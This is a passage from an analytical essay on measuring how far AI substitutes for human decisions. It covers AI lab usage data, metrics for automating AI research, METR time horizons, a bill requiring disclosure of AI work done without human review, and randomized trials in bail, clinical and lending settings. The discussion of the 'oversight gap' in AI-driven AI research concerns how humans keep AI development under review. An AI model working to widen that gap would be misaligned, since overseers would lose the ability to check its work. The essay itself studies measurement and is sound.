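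Anthropic left out non-interactive use, such as scheduled runs that no person follows, and acknowledges that this is a substantial share of activity. People presumably make a smaller share of the decisions there. If they make 70% of planning decisions in interactive sessions but 10% in non-interactive use, and non-interactive use contains 40% of all planning decisions, their overall share is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10% = 46%. The omission could distort trends even more, because a job drops out of the data when a company switches it from supervised to scheduled. The published share could then stay at 70% while people's overall share keeps falling.

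The shares also have no baseline for who would have made the decisions without Claude. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, and people in other occupations 29%. Verified success means that a classifier judged the session successful and found firm evidence, such as passing tests. Some of the people in other occupations could not have written the software themselves. When an accountant builds a tool with Claude, Claude's execution decisions may replace those of a programmer the accountant would have hired, or they may replace nobody's because the tool would not otherwise have been built.

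### AI research

Measuring substitution matters most in research on AI itself, because AI systems that help to improve AI could speed up their own development. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that this could bring forward dangerous capabilities as well as safety research, and it's unclear which would gain more. They are also concerned with the *oversight gap*, their term for the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen this gap because agents produce more work for people to review, or narrow it by freeing researchers to review that work.

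Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics and recommend using them in combination. The one that most directly measures how far AI replaces human decision-makers is a survey of staff after each high-stakes decision, such as whether to launch a large training run or release a model. Staff would report whether AI drew up the options, supplied analysis, drafted the memo, made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged, or raised a concern that changed the decision. A record of an executive's approval would not show any of this. But staff may understate the AI's role to protect their reputations. The answers would also reveal a company's strategy, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with industry-wide totals.

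Several of the other metrics are easier to collect but measure the replacement of human decision-makers less directly. Time-tracking software could show researchers moving from writing code to reviewing AI's code, which Chan and colleagues would regard as strong evidence of automation, but it couldn't show how much mental effort the reviewing takes. A list of the actions that AI systems are allowed to take without human approval shows what a company permits, but its agents may seldom use those permissions.

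*Capital share* is the percentage of research spending that goes to computing. It resembles the income shares in Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model, and it can also change without any task passing to a machine. A laboratory that spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on staff has a capital share of 75%. If it doubles its computing budget to train a larger model, the share rises to 86%, even though no researcher has handed over any work.

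All of these metrics would be easier to interpret with a list of what AI researchers do. The US government's occupational database is too coarse for this, since one of its tasks for computer scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, proposes a list of more than sixty tasks in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing research, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analyzing results, and communicating them. Epoch AI rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a human mostly directs the work and reviews everything. At 4, AI does most of the task from a general request while a human supervises, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement.

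Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective and hopes that others will find better ways to make them. The ratings are also ranks, so counting the tasks rated 4 or higher is safer than taking an average. That count still depends on how the list divides the work. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. This makes progress easier to see, but it gives more entries to areas where automation is uneven. As a result, 30 of 60 tasks would not necessarily be half of the work. Some tasks may also disappear before anyone automates them. For example, AI systems may not need the summary memos that human researchers write for one another.

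### Agents in OpenAI's research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's own researchers use coding agents. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, they had run for less total time than the humans worked. Agents therefore accounted for 76% of the combined hours (3.1 of every 4.1). As with the similar figure for Anthropic's staff, this isn't the share of the work that people would otherwise have done, and running several subagents at once raises the figure.

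OpenAI also sorted the agents' output into Epoch AI's categories, measuring it in tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. In January most of the output was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the output.

That fraction doesn't show how much of the planning people do. Planning takes few words, whoever does it. A decision to cancel a project may fit in one sentence, while the project's code runs to thousands of lines. To find the AI's share of planning, OpenAI would need to compare the agents' planning with the researchers', but the token data cover only the agents' output. OpenAI states that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. The token counts are consistent with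 that, but they would be much the same if researchers routinely adopted an agent's short suggestions about what to do next.

Data on interventions come closer to measuring dependence on people. Using a classifier, OpenAI found that agents' success rates generally rose between January and July on tasks of varying difficulty. However, over half of the successful tasks that would take a human 4 to 8 hours involved at least one human intervention. If each such task counts as one decision, the agents' α is below 0.5, and by Mairittha and colleagues' rule they would be a front for hidden human labor. That label would poorly fit an agent that does most of a day's work and needs one hint, but the count treats a one-line hint the same as a completely new research plan. It also leaves out failed tasks and those with uncertain outcomes, so it doesn't give the share of all such tasks that agents complete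 alone.

The clearest sign of substitution in OpenAI's data may be that researchers now ask other teams fewer questions. They post less in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions have not moved to another channel run by people. Attendance at several teams' troubleshooting office hours fell in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. This evidence is limited and partly anecdotal, but unlike running time or tokens, it has a baseline because people used to answer these questions.

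### Why time horizons measure ability

Forecasters of AI research automation often rely on the *time horizon*, a measure from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR gives AI agents a set of tasks and times people on the same tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, it then fits a logistic curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

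METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that a time horizon measures how long a task takes humans, not how long an agent can work by itself, though the two are often confused. In its February study, Anthropic compared METR's estimate of nearly 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code, which lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warned that the two figures are not directly comparable, but still took them together as a sign that people give models less latitude than the models can handle. The comparison adds little support for that conclusion, since a model might finish a five-hour human task in 42 minutes.

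People also cannot safely delegate every task shorter than the horizon. METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours, and its odds of success double each time the task length halves. It would then succeed on 80% of 2.5-hour tasks (odds of 4 to 1), but would reach 98% (odds of 49 to 1) only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less.

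Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the degree of automation. METR expects that an AI that needed half as many human interventions would probably fail in more complex ways that take more human labor to fix. If a model needs 10 interventions of 6 minutes each and its successor needs 5 of 12 minutes each, people spend an hour intervening in both cases.

The tests also leave out much of what researchers do. In Epoch AI's example, a researcher may have to coordinate five projects at once and deal with a million lines of code without a clear criterion for success. Even a perfect test of ability would not measure substitution, because the loan software would have the same horizon whether the lender used it on every file or on none.

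### What H.R. 10180 would require

Companies mostly choose which of these figures to publish. According to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the vast majority of information on matters such as their progress toward automating AI research is not subject to any disclosure requirement.

A bill in the US House of Representatives, H.R. 10180, would partly change this. The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) covers agreements for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to test advanced AI systems before their release. Each agreement would have to require the developer to disclose, at the NIST director's request, how far AI had assisted or carried out the research and development behind the system. The director could request, for example, a metric that the developer already keeps, an estimate of how much of this AI use took place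 without human review, and a description of the method behind the estimate. The tests would also have to cover the system's ability to do AI research on its own, so NIST could compare that ability with the reported AI use.

A developer would have to disclose the information only if it had signed an agreement and the director asked for it, and the bill does not require developers to sign. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, describes the bill as giving federal evaluators authority to request these estimates. Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced it on August 27, 2026. OurCongress' *H.R. 10180* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology and lists no roll-call votes. In September, PRIA's *Self-Improving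 AI Monitoring Act*, an entry in a legislation tracker, still listed the bill's status as introduced.

The bill doesn't define human review, so the estimate could vary greatly with the definition used. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, a human reviewed 68% of code changes in some way by April 2026, but left a written comment on only 21%. If the same shares applied to AI-written changes, the company could report that 32% went without human review, or 79% if it counted only reviews with comments. The loan office could report 0%, because the officer signs every file. The description of the method would have to show which kind of review the developer counted.

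## Comparing decisions made with and without the AI

Records of agent use show what happened with the AI but not what would have happened without it. Researchers can fill this gap by comparing two versions of the same decision. The AI and the human each influenced the decision if it would have come out differently without them.

To apply this to a loan application, we need three answers: the AI's recommendation (A), the decision the officer would make without seeing it (D(0)), and the decision the officer makes after seeing it (D(1)). *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses this notation to analyze a trial of algorithmic advice to judges. If D(0) and D(1) differ, seeing the recommendation changed the officer's decision, and if A and D(1) differ, the officer overrode the recommendation.

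### The 150, the 50 and the 800

In the loan office, the officer's first verdicts stand in for D(0), and the 1,000 files fall into three groups.

| Files | Officer alone and AI alone | Actual decision | If we remove the AI | If we remove the officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | Same answer | The shared answer | No change | No change |
| 150 | Different answers | The AI's answer | Decision changes | No change |
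| 50 | Different answers | The officer's answer | No change | Decision changes |

The 800 decisions are overdetermined, because the officer alone or the AI alone would have reached the same result. Removing either one changes none of them, so neither gets credit for them under a measure based on differences. The software's vendor could correctly claim that the AI's answer prevailed on 950 files, and the officer could correctly claim that the first verdict prevailed on 850. These claims add up to 1,800 decisions in an office that made 1,000, because each includes the 800. Comparing decisions doesn't show how to divide the credit for those files, so that requires a separate rule.

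The 50 reversals are much easier to find than the 150, because any lender that stores both recommendations and decisions can count them. Finding the 150 requires the human's first verdicts, which ordinary records don't contain. A lender that publishes only its override rate therefore reports the human's influence on decisions but not the AI's.

Agreement between the final decisions and the AI's recommendations doesn't show what people would have decided without the AI. Each of the three offices below handles 1,000 files and has 95% agreement.

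| Office | Agreement before seeing the AI's answer | Switches to the AI's answer | Final agreement | Decisions the AI changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent officer | 950 | 0 of 50 | 95% | 0 |
| Our loan office | 800 | 150 of 200 | 95% | 150 |
| Deferential officer | 500 | 450 of 500 | 95% | 450 |

All three officers also have the same override rate, 5%. The AI's influence ranges from nothing to almost half of all decisions.

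### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

Laboratory studies mostly use three measures of how far people follow advice. The *agreement fraction* is the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice, which is 950 / 1,000 = 95% in the loan office.

The *switch fraction* leaves out the cases where the officer and the AI agreed from the start:

switch fraction = decisions changed to the AI's answer / initial disagreements = 150 / 200 = 75%

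The switch fraction measures how often the officer adopts the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it, but not how often the AI changes a decision overall. If the officer and the AI had initially disagreed on only 20 of the 1,000 files and the officer had switched on 15, the switch fraction would still be 75%, but the AI would have changed 1.5% of the decisions instead of 15%. The share of decisions that the AI changed is the switch fraction multiplied by the share of files on which they initially disagreed (75% × 20% = 15% in the original example).

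Both fractions suit yes-or-no decisions. For amounts, researchers use the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose the officer first sets a loan at $20,000, the software recommends $30,000, and the officer settles on $26,000. The weight is 6,000 / 10,000 = 0.6, so the officer moved 60% of the way toward the advice. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means the officer fully adopted it. The weight is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, and it can be misleadingly large when the two are close. If the software had recommended $20,100 and the officer had gone up to $20,500 for some other reason, the weight would be 5. An average weight of 0.5 is also ambiguous, since every officer may have moved halfway toward the advice, or half may have adopted it while the other half ignored it.

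Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed how researchers use these measures in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. They narrowed 729 search results to 22 studies that tested whether people follow advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Of these, 16 measured the accuracy of final decisions, 8 the agreement fraction and 8 the switch fraction. The review left out studies that measured only agreement or switching, so these two measures are probably more common in the field as a whole than in this sample. The review's appendix prints the formula for the weight of advice upside down, which would turn the 0.6 into 1.67.

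Most of this evidence comes from people with little stake in the task. In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were laypeople or crowd workers, and 7 studies simulated the AI instead of using a real one. A switch fraction from such an experiment is a poor guide to the behavior of an experienced loan officer who must answer for bad loans.

### What a first verdict can miss

Twenty of the 22 studies had people decide, see the advice, and decide again, as the loan officer does. This two-stage design gives researchers both D(0) and D(1) for the same person and case, so they can count individual changes.

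However, recording a first verdict may change the second. An officer who has written down "deny" has thought about the file and may want to defend that answer, whereas an officer who sees the recommendation first may never form an independent view. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing" (techniques that make people think before they accept advice) among the interventions that improved reliance on AI. Requiring a first verdict has much the same effect, so the 150 may be too low for an office where officers see the recommendation as soon as they open the file.

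People may also behave differently because the design shows them they are being watched. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), a workplace experiment, asked workers for a choice before showing them the AI's recommendation, in order to isolate the AI's effect. This also showed workers that the researchers could reliably track how often they adopted the advice. That suited an experiment about workers' concern for their image, but in a loan office it could discourage officers from switching to the AI's recommendation even when it is right.

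The design can also overstate the AI's influence, because people sometimes change their minds on a second look without any advice. Suppose the officer reconsidered the 200 disputed files without seeing the recommendations and changed the verdict on 20. It would then be wrong to credit the AI with all 150 switches. A lender can check for both problems by randomly assigning files to three procedures: advice from the start, advice after a first verdict, and a second look with no advice. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, recommends randomizing what reviewers see and comparing their decisions with those of people who work without the AI.

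In the loan office, the first verdict also misses some of the AI's influence, because the officer gives it before seeing the recommendation but after the software has gathered the documents and worked out the applicant's income. If the software's treatment of freelance income has already determined the decision, the officer and the software will agree, and the file counts among the 800. Suppose that an officer working from the original documents would have decided 60 of the 800 differently, and that the results for the other 200 files stayed the same. Removing the AI completely would then change 210 decisions instead of 150, and only 740 would be overdetermined.

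The hiring study *Better Together: Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025) (not the child protection study with a similar title) uses two experiments to separate these effects. In the first, every candidate completes an interview with an AI, but only a randomly chosen group of recruiters sees the resulting report, which isolates the report's effect. The second tests the whole AI-assisted process, including the effect of candidates dropping out at the AI interview. A lender measuring how far AI had replaced its officers would need the second kind of comparison, because most of the human work eliminated was preparing files.

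Agreement and switching are harder to measure when people converse with a language model. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that the model may give arguments for both options or recommend neither, and that a user may accept its argument but reject its conclusion. There is then no single piece of advice to agree with or switch to, and no clear moment to record the user's initial decision. They suggest measuring how much of the model's text remains in the final version, or tracking its influence from one message to the next. A randomized comparison avoids the problem because it needs only the final decisions of people who had the model and people who didn't.

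### Withholding advice at random: Dane County

In a field trial, researchers give the AI's output to decision-makers in a randomly chosen part of their real cases and withhold it in the rest. Decision-makers don't have to record a first verdict before seeing the output. However, researchers observe only one decision per case, either D(0) without the AI or D(1) with it, so they can compare groups of cases but can't identify the individual decisions that the AI changed.

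*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports what it describes as the first such trial of risk scores for judges, held in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a "signature bond", which requires only a promise to return to court, or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. The PSA is much simpler than a modern AI system, but the trial's design works for any kind of advice.

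Court staff calculated the PSA in every case and gave the printout to the judge only if the case number was even. Because every case had a recommendation, the researchers could measure how often judges who hadn't seen it agreed with it by coincidence. The table shows interim data on 1,891 people, using only each person's first case in the study.

| | PSA withheld | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
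| Decision matches the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommends it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Signature bond when the PSA recommends it | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Signature bonds in all cases | 74.8% | 74.4% |

Seeing the PSA's recommendation raised judges' agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0 points, so the data are compatible with an effect of roughly 2 to 10 points. Most of the 75.5% agreement when judges saw the PSA would therefore have existed anyway. Without the group that didn't see it, an observer could have mistaken that agreement for evidence that the PSA largely determined the judges' decisions.

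The bottom row shows how an average can hide changes that cancel out. Judges issued 705 signature bonds in each group. They demanded cash bail more often when the PSA recommended it and less often when it didn't, and the two shifts almost offset each other, so Imai and colleagues found little overall effect on the severity of decisions. A trial of the loan software could hide changes in the same way. If 75 of the 150 switches turned approvals into denials and 75 did the reverse, the lender would approve 630 applications with or without the recommendations, and comparing approval rates would show no influence.

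Judges imposed signature bonds in 83.8% of women's cases when they saw the PSA, compared with 79.1% when they didn't. Among men, the share was slightly lower with the PSA, at 71.8% compared with 73.6%. Imai and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. With just 400 women in the sample, the difference among women could easily be due to chance.

Comparing agreement instead of severity removes much of the cancellation, but not all of it. The 5.6-point rise in agreement is the share of decisions that moved toward the recommendation minus the share that moved away from it. If every change was toward the recommendation, the PSA changed 5.6% of the decisions. But if 10% moved toward it and 4.4% moved away, perhaps because some judges distrusted the scores, the PSA changed 14.4% of the decisions and agreement still rose by 5.6 points.

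The number of decisions that would change without the human can be counted directly. In Dane County, judges who saw the PSA rejected its recommendation in 232 of 948 cases, so replacing them with the PSA would have changed 24.5% of decisions. In the loan office, removing the AI changes three times as many decisions as removing the human. In Dane County, removing the judge would probably have changed several times as many decisions as removing the PSA, although the trial results are also consistent with removing the PSA causing a larger number of changes that offset each other.

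The final report covers more cases, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), a summary of that report, describes modest, statistically significant shifts toward the recommendations. The effect was larger in some groups. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 58% got a signature bond when the PSA was withheld and 45% when it was shown. Anyone judging whether software materially influences decisions would want to see such groups separately, because an average over all cases can understate a strong effect on some people.

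Researchers who run field trials assume that advice in one case doesn't affect decisions in another. A judge who sees the PSA in half of all cases may learn what it tends to recommend and apply that to the other half, which would make the two groups more alike and the PSA's influence look smaller. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first cases partly to make this assumption more credible. Researchers can also randomize decision-makers instead of cases, so that some never get the advice, but then they need many decision-makers.

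### Trials of language-model advice

Most recent trials of language models in real clinics measure patients' health or the quality of decisions, and few count the decisions that changed. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports on a trial in 16 Kenyan facilities between April and July 2025. The trial randomized 103 clinical officers to work with or without a language model and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The result doesn't show how much the model influenced the officers, who could have changed many prescriptions without affecting how many patients recovered.

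*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an earlier evaluation in 16 Kenyan clinics, comes closer to counting changes. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found that clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of encounters after getting the model's advice. This suggests the advice changed at most 38% of the notes, though clinicians might have made some of those edits anyway, and those who ignored the advice in one case may still have learned from it for later cases.

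*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial of a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers trained a classifier to tell from a physician's notes whether the chatbot had been involved, and it did little better than guessing. Diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans also didn't differ significantly. The paper presents these results as compelling evidence that physicians didn't simply adopt the chatbot's output. They do make wholesale copying unlikely, but a classifier that relies on systematic differences can miss changes that vary from patient to patient, and there may be differences too small for the trial to detect.

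AI can also influence a decision-maker who never sees its advice. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a month-long experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. The researchers randomly chose which physicians' patients could use a chatbot. Its advice tended to steer patients away from medication and toward diagnostic tests, and the physicians' decisions shifted in the same directions. An override rate or switch fraction could not have detected this influence, because the physicians received no recommendation to reverse or adopt. A chatbot could similarly influence a loan officer whose applicants use it to prepare their applications.

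Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned job applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent or a human, while human recruiters evaluated the interviews and chose whom to hire. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* notes that their study tracked job offers, retention and productivity. Because humans made the final decision in both groups, any difference in offers comes from who conducted the interview, an influence that the loan office's first verdicts don't capture.

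### Influence is not quality

Following the AI's advice counts as influence whether the advice is right or wrong. If 120 of the loan officer's 150 switches corrected a mistake and 30 introduced one, the AI improved the lender's decisions. If the numbers were reversed, the AI would have made the decisions worse, but it would still have influenced 150 of them.

Researchers split the switch fraction according to whether the person or the AI was right. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people adopt correct advice after a wrong first answer. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they keep a correct first answer despite wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Their relative AI reliance was 64.3% and their relative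 self-reliance was 64.6%, so they gave up a correct answer about a third of the time when the advice was wrong.

The model influenced physicians more when it cited a source, whether its advice was right or wrong. Physicians adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it came with a supporting citation, compared with 34% without one. When the advice was wrong, the share who kept their correct answer was 35% with a citation and 92% without one. The questions with and without citations may have differed in other ways, so the citation may not explain the whole gap. Still, a company that measured only the switch fraction could easily mistake an increase for a sign that its AI had become more helpful.

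Average scores can also hide the AI's influence. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked on diagnostic cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points with a plausible range of −4 to 8. Scores could stay flat whether the physicians ignored the model or it corrected some of their answers and made others worse. Reviewers found both improvements and harm in the Kenyan clinics with 1,469 records. Of 115 harmful recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes, while in 118 encounters clinicians completely removed a risk present in their initial notes.

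Human influence isn't always beneficial either. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who more often overrode the results of a hiring test made worse hires on average. The loan officer's 50 reversals show that the officer has an effect, but the lender needs repayment data to learn whether that effect is good.

Even repayment data are incomplete, because nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*. It also affects bail decisions, since a judge who demands cash bail never learns how the person would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that random assignment partly solves it. In the group without the PSA, 52.4% of people got a signature bond and committed no new crime, compared with 53.1% in the group with the PSA. Nobody knows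 what share of all the people would have committed no new crime on a signature bond, but it should be about the same in both groups because they were assigned at random. If judges with the PSA correctly released 0.7 percentage points more people, they must have unnecessarily demanded cash bail from 0.7 points fewer.

That difference is too small to distinguish from chance, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement on any of their measures. They also estimated that the PSA, deciding alone, would require unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges did. In the full trial, the rates of new crime were also similar, at 28% with the PSA and 27% without it, although the PSA had moved decisions toward its recommendations. Griffin and colleagues suspect that the scores predicted behavior poorly and that bail itself deterred few people. They estimate that the judge's choice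 could affect the behavior of only about 5% of those arrested.

### When nobody decides without AI

A comparison with unaided humans depends on how well those humans decide, and working with AI can change how well people decide on their own. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that people who let AI do their thinking may lose the skill and motivation to solve problems themselves.

This can raise or lower the measured influence even if the software stays the same. Suppose that after five years of using the software, the loan officer has come to judge files much as it does. The officer now initially disagrees with it on only 40 files and switches on 30. The AI seems to change 30 decisions instead of 150, though it may influence the office more than before. Alternatively, the officer may have lost the ability to assess a file, so that their first verdicts are erratic. If the officer then disagreed on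 300 files and switched on 270, the AI would seem nearly twice as influential as at the start, and more valuable too, only because the officer's unaided judgment had become worse.

A lender has to choose which human decisions to compare with those made using the AI. Decisions that today's loan officers make without the AI show what would happen if it broke down. Decisions from before the AI was introduced show how experienced officers used to judge applications, but the applicants and the economy have changed since. To estimate what officers whose skills hadn't faded from relying on the AI would decide on today's applications, the lender would have to keep some officers in practice without it, which is expensive.

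Once everyone uses AI, ordinary records no longer show how today's staff decide without it, so someone has to run an experiment to find out. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) did this by withholding AI advice on only one case per clinician, chosen at random from the four to six difficult cases each clinician decided. Clinicians made 225 decisions without advice, of which 47.1% were optimal. A clinician may already have seen advice on several similar cases before the unaided one, so the baseline isn't entirely free of the AI's influence.

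A lender could do the same continuously by withholding the recommendation on 50 random files in each batch of 1,000. If the officer matched the hidden recommendation on 80% of those files and the visible one on 95% of the rest, the estimated effect of showing the recommendation would be 15 percentage points. The margin of error would be about 11 points after one batch and 3.5 after ten. To measure the effect of the AI's preparation too, the lender would have to give the officer the original documents and the original 30 minutes for each of those 50 files. That would add 22.5 hours to the 50 hours a batch now takes.

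The people in the unaided group may also turn to a different AI. An updated version of *First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports a 2026 experiment in which 101 physicians each worked on six cases. For two cases they could use the internet and medical references but no AI tools, for two they had a dedicated chat with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked, including commercial AI products. The last condition is probably closest to how many physicians now work, so the experimenters had to impose the condition without AI. Similarly, if the lender switched off its loan software, an officer might paste the applicant's file into a general chatbot. Comparing decisions made with and without the software would then measure the influence of that software, but not how far AI had replaced the officer's own judgment.

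## Dividing an outcome between human and machine

Comparing decisions with and without the AI assigns no credit to either the officer or the software for the loan office's 800 overdetermined files. An insurer or a court may still want a single figure for each side's share of the outcome. Several formulas produce one, but their results can differ widely for the same office.

### Entropy and the information share

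*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) measures the human's share of an outcome by how hard it would be to guess the outcome from the AI's output alone. The share is 0 if the output always reveals the outcome and 1 if it reveals nothing about it.

The formula uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a rare event carries more than a common one. Entropy is the average surprise over all possible outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a lender that approves everyone has an entropy of 0. The loan office approves 63% of applications and denies 37%, so the entropy of its outcome, Z, is:

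H(Z) = 0.63 × log₂(1/0.63) + 0.37 × log₂(1/0.37) ≈ 0.951 bits

Most of that uncertainty disappears once we know the software's recommendation, Y. When the software recommends approval, the officer denies only 10 of 600 applications, which leaves 0.122 bits. When it recommends denial, the officer approves 40 of 400, which leaves 0.469 bits. The average, weighted by the number of files, is the *conditional entropy*:

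H(Z|Y) = 0.6 × 0.122 + 0.4 × 0.469 ≈ 0.261 bits

human share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z) = 0.261 / 0.951 ≈ 0.27

This ratio is the *information share*, the part of the variation in outcomes that the AI's variables don't account for. At 27%, it is more than five times the override rate of 5%, but it doesn't mean that the officer decided 27% of the files. Entropy rises steeply when a nearly certain outcome becomes slightly less certain, so a few reversals add a lot to the share. If software recommended approving half of all applicants and denying the rest, and an officer reversed 11% of the approvals and 11% of the denials, the officer's share would be 50%.

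### Weapons and rectangles

Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a weapon that finds objects and classifies each as a target or as something that only resembles one. A human operator gets the classification and separate information (such as a camera image if the weapon uses radar), then decides whether to fire. The weapon and the operator each have a *sensitivity*, the ability to tell targets from other objects. The table gives the human share for a perfectly rational operator who shares the priorities of the weapon's designers.

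| Weapon's sensitivity compared with the operator's | Human share |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Close to 1 |
| Equal, both low | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Equal, both high | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| More than double | Under 0.2 |
| More than triple | Close to 0 |

The operator can overrule the weapon in every row, so the right to decide doesn't guarantee a large share. The operator's share can rise when the two sides have different priorities, because a rational operator relies less on advice that serves someone else's priorities. With a weapon three times as sensitive as the operator, the share rises from under 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5 if their thresholds for calling something a target differ more than tenfold.

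The share is also the same whether the weapon waits for the operator's approval or fires unless the operator stops it, though these arrangements are one level apart on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The model leaves out time, so it doesn't capture the difference between an operator who has four seconds to stop a shot and one whose approval the weapon must wait for.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compares real people with the rational operator. In its experiment, 60 students played factory inspectors. Each student judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed an automated aid's verdict. The experimenters set the aid's sensitivity, and they controlled the students' sensitivity by making the rectangles easier or harder to tell apart.

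| Student | Aid | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

A second experiment gave 30 weak students two strong aids. With an aid that shared their priorities, the prediction was again 12% and the measured share was 43%. With one that had very different priorities, the figures were 73% and 85%. Across all six conditions, predicted and measured shares rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.98, but the prediction was far too low for weak students with a strong aid that shared their priorities.

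Those students overrated their own ability and would have made better decisions by ignoring the rectangles and following the light. Their 46% was a real human contribution that made the results worse, so a lender can't take a higher information share as a sign of better oversight.

### When the information share misleads

The formula attributes everything the AI's output can't predict to the human, including noise. If the loan officer had picked the 10 and the 40 reversals at random, the share would still be 0.27. An officer who ignored the software and tossed a coin for every file would have a share of 1. One who reversed every recommendation would have a share of 0 despite an override rate of 100%, because the recommendation would still predict every decision.

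A careful reviewer who always agrees with the machine also gets an information share of 0. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes such a case in an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator starts a wash cycle. About one alert in 4,000 is false, and washing a full tank wastes about 5,040 shekels' worth of milk and detergent. Climbing up to check a tank that really is empty delays production at a cost of 750 shekels. Operators estimated that 90% of the time they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty. Even when an operator suspects a false alert, the alert is right 99.8% of the time, so the expected cost is about 11 shekels for washing and 748 for checking. The best policy is therefore to obey every alert, which makes the operator's information share 0.

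Douer and colleagues then described to five people at the factory a case in which a false alert had ruined a full tank. The operator thought the control-room worker in that case had acted mostly correctly, but the shift supervisor, the finance chief and the quality manager held the worker fully responsible. Five opinions from one factory don't establish a general pattern, but the factory example does show that the formula can give a share of 0 to a sensible policy as well as a negligent one.

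The formula also doesn't measure how the officer came to agree. It uses only recommendations and final decisions, so an officer who reached 950 of the AI's answers independently gets the same share as one who switched to the AI's answer on 450 files, provided their reversals fall in the same places. Whatever the two sides have in common is assigned to the AI. The result changes if the calculation starts from the officer instead. Suppose that 75 of the officer's 150 switches were from approval to denial and 75 were from denial to approval. The officer's first verdicts then account for 37% of the uncertainty about the outcome, which would leave the AI a share of 0.63. The recommendations account for 73%, and the two percentages add up to more than 100% because the recommendations and first verdicts overlap.

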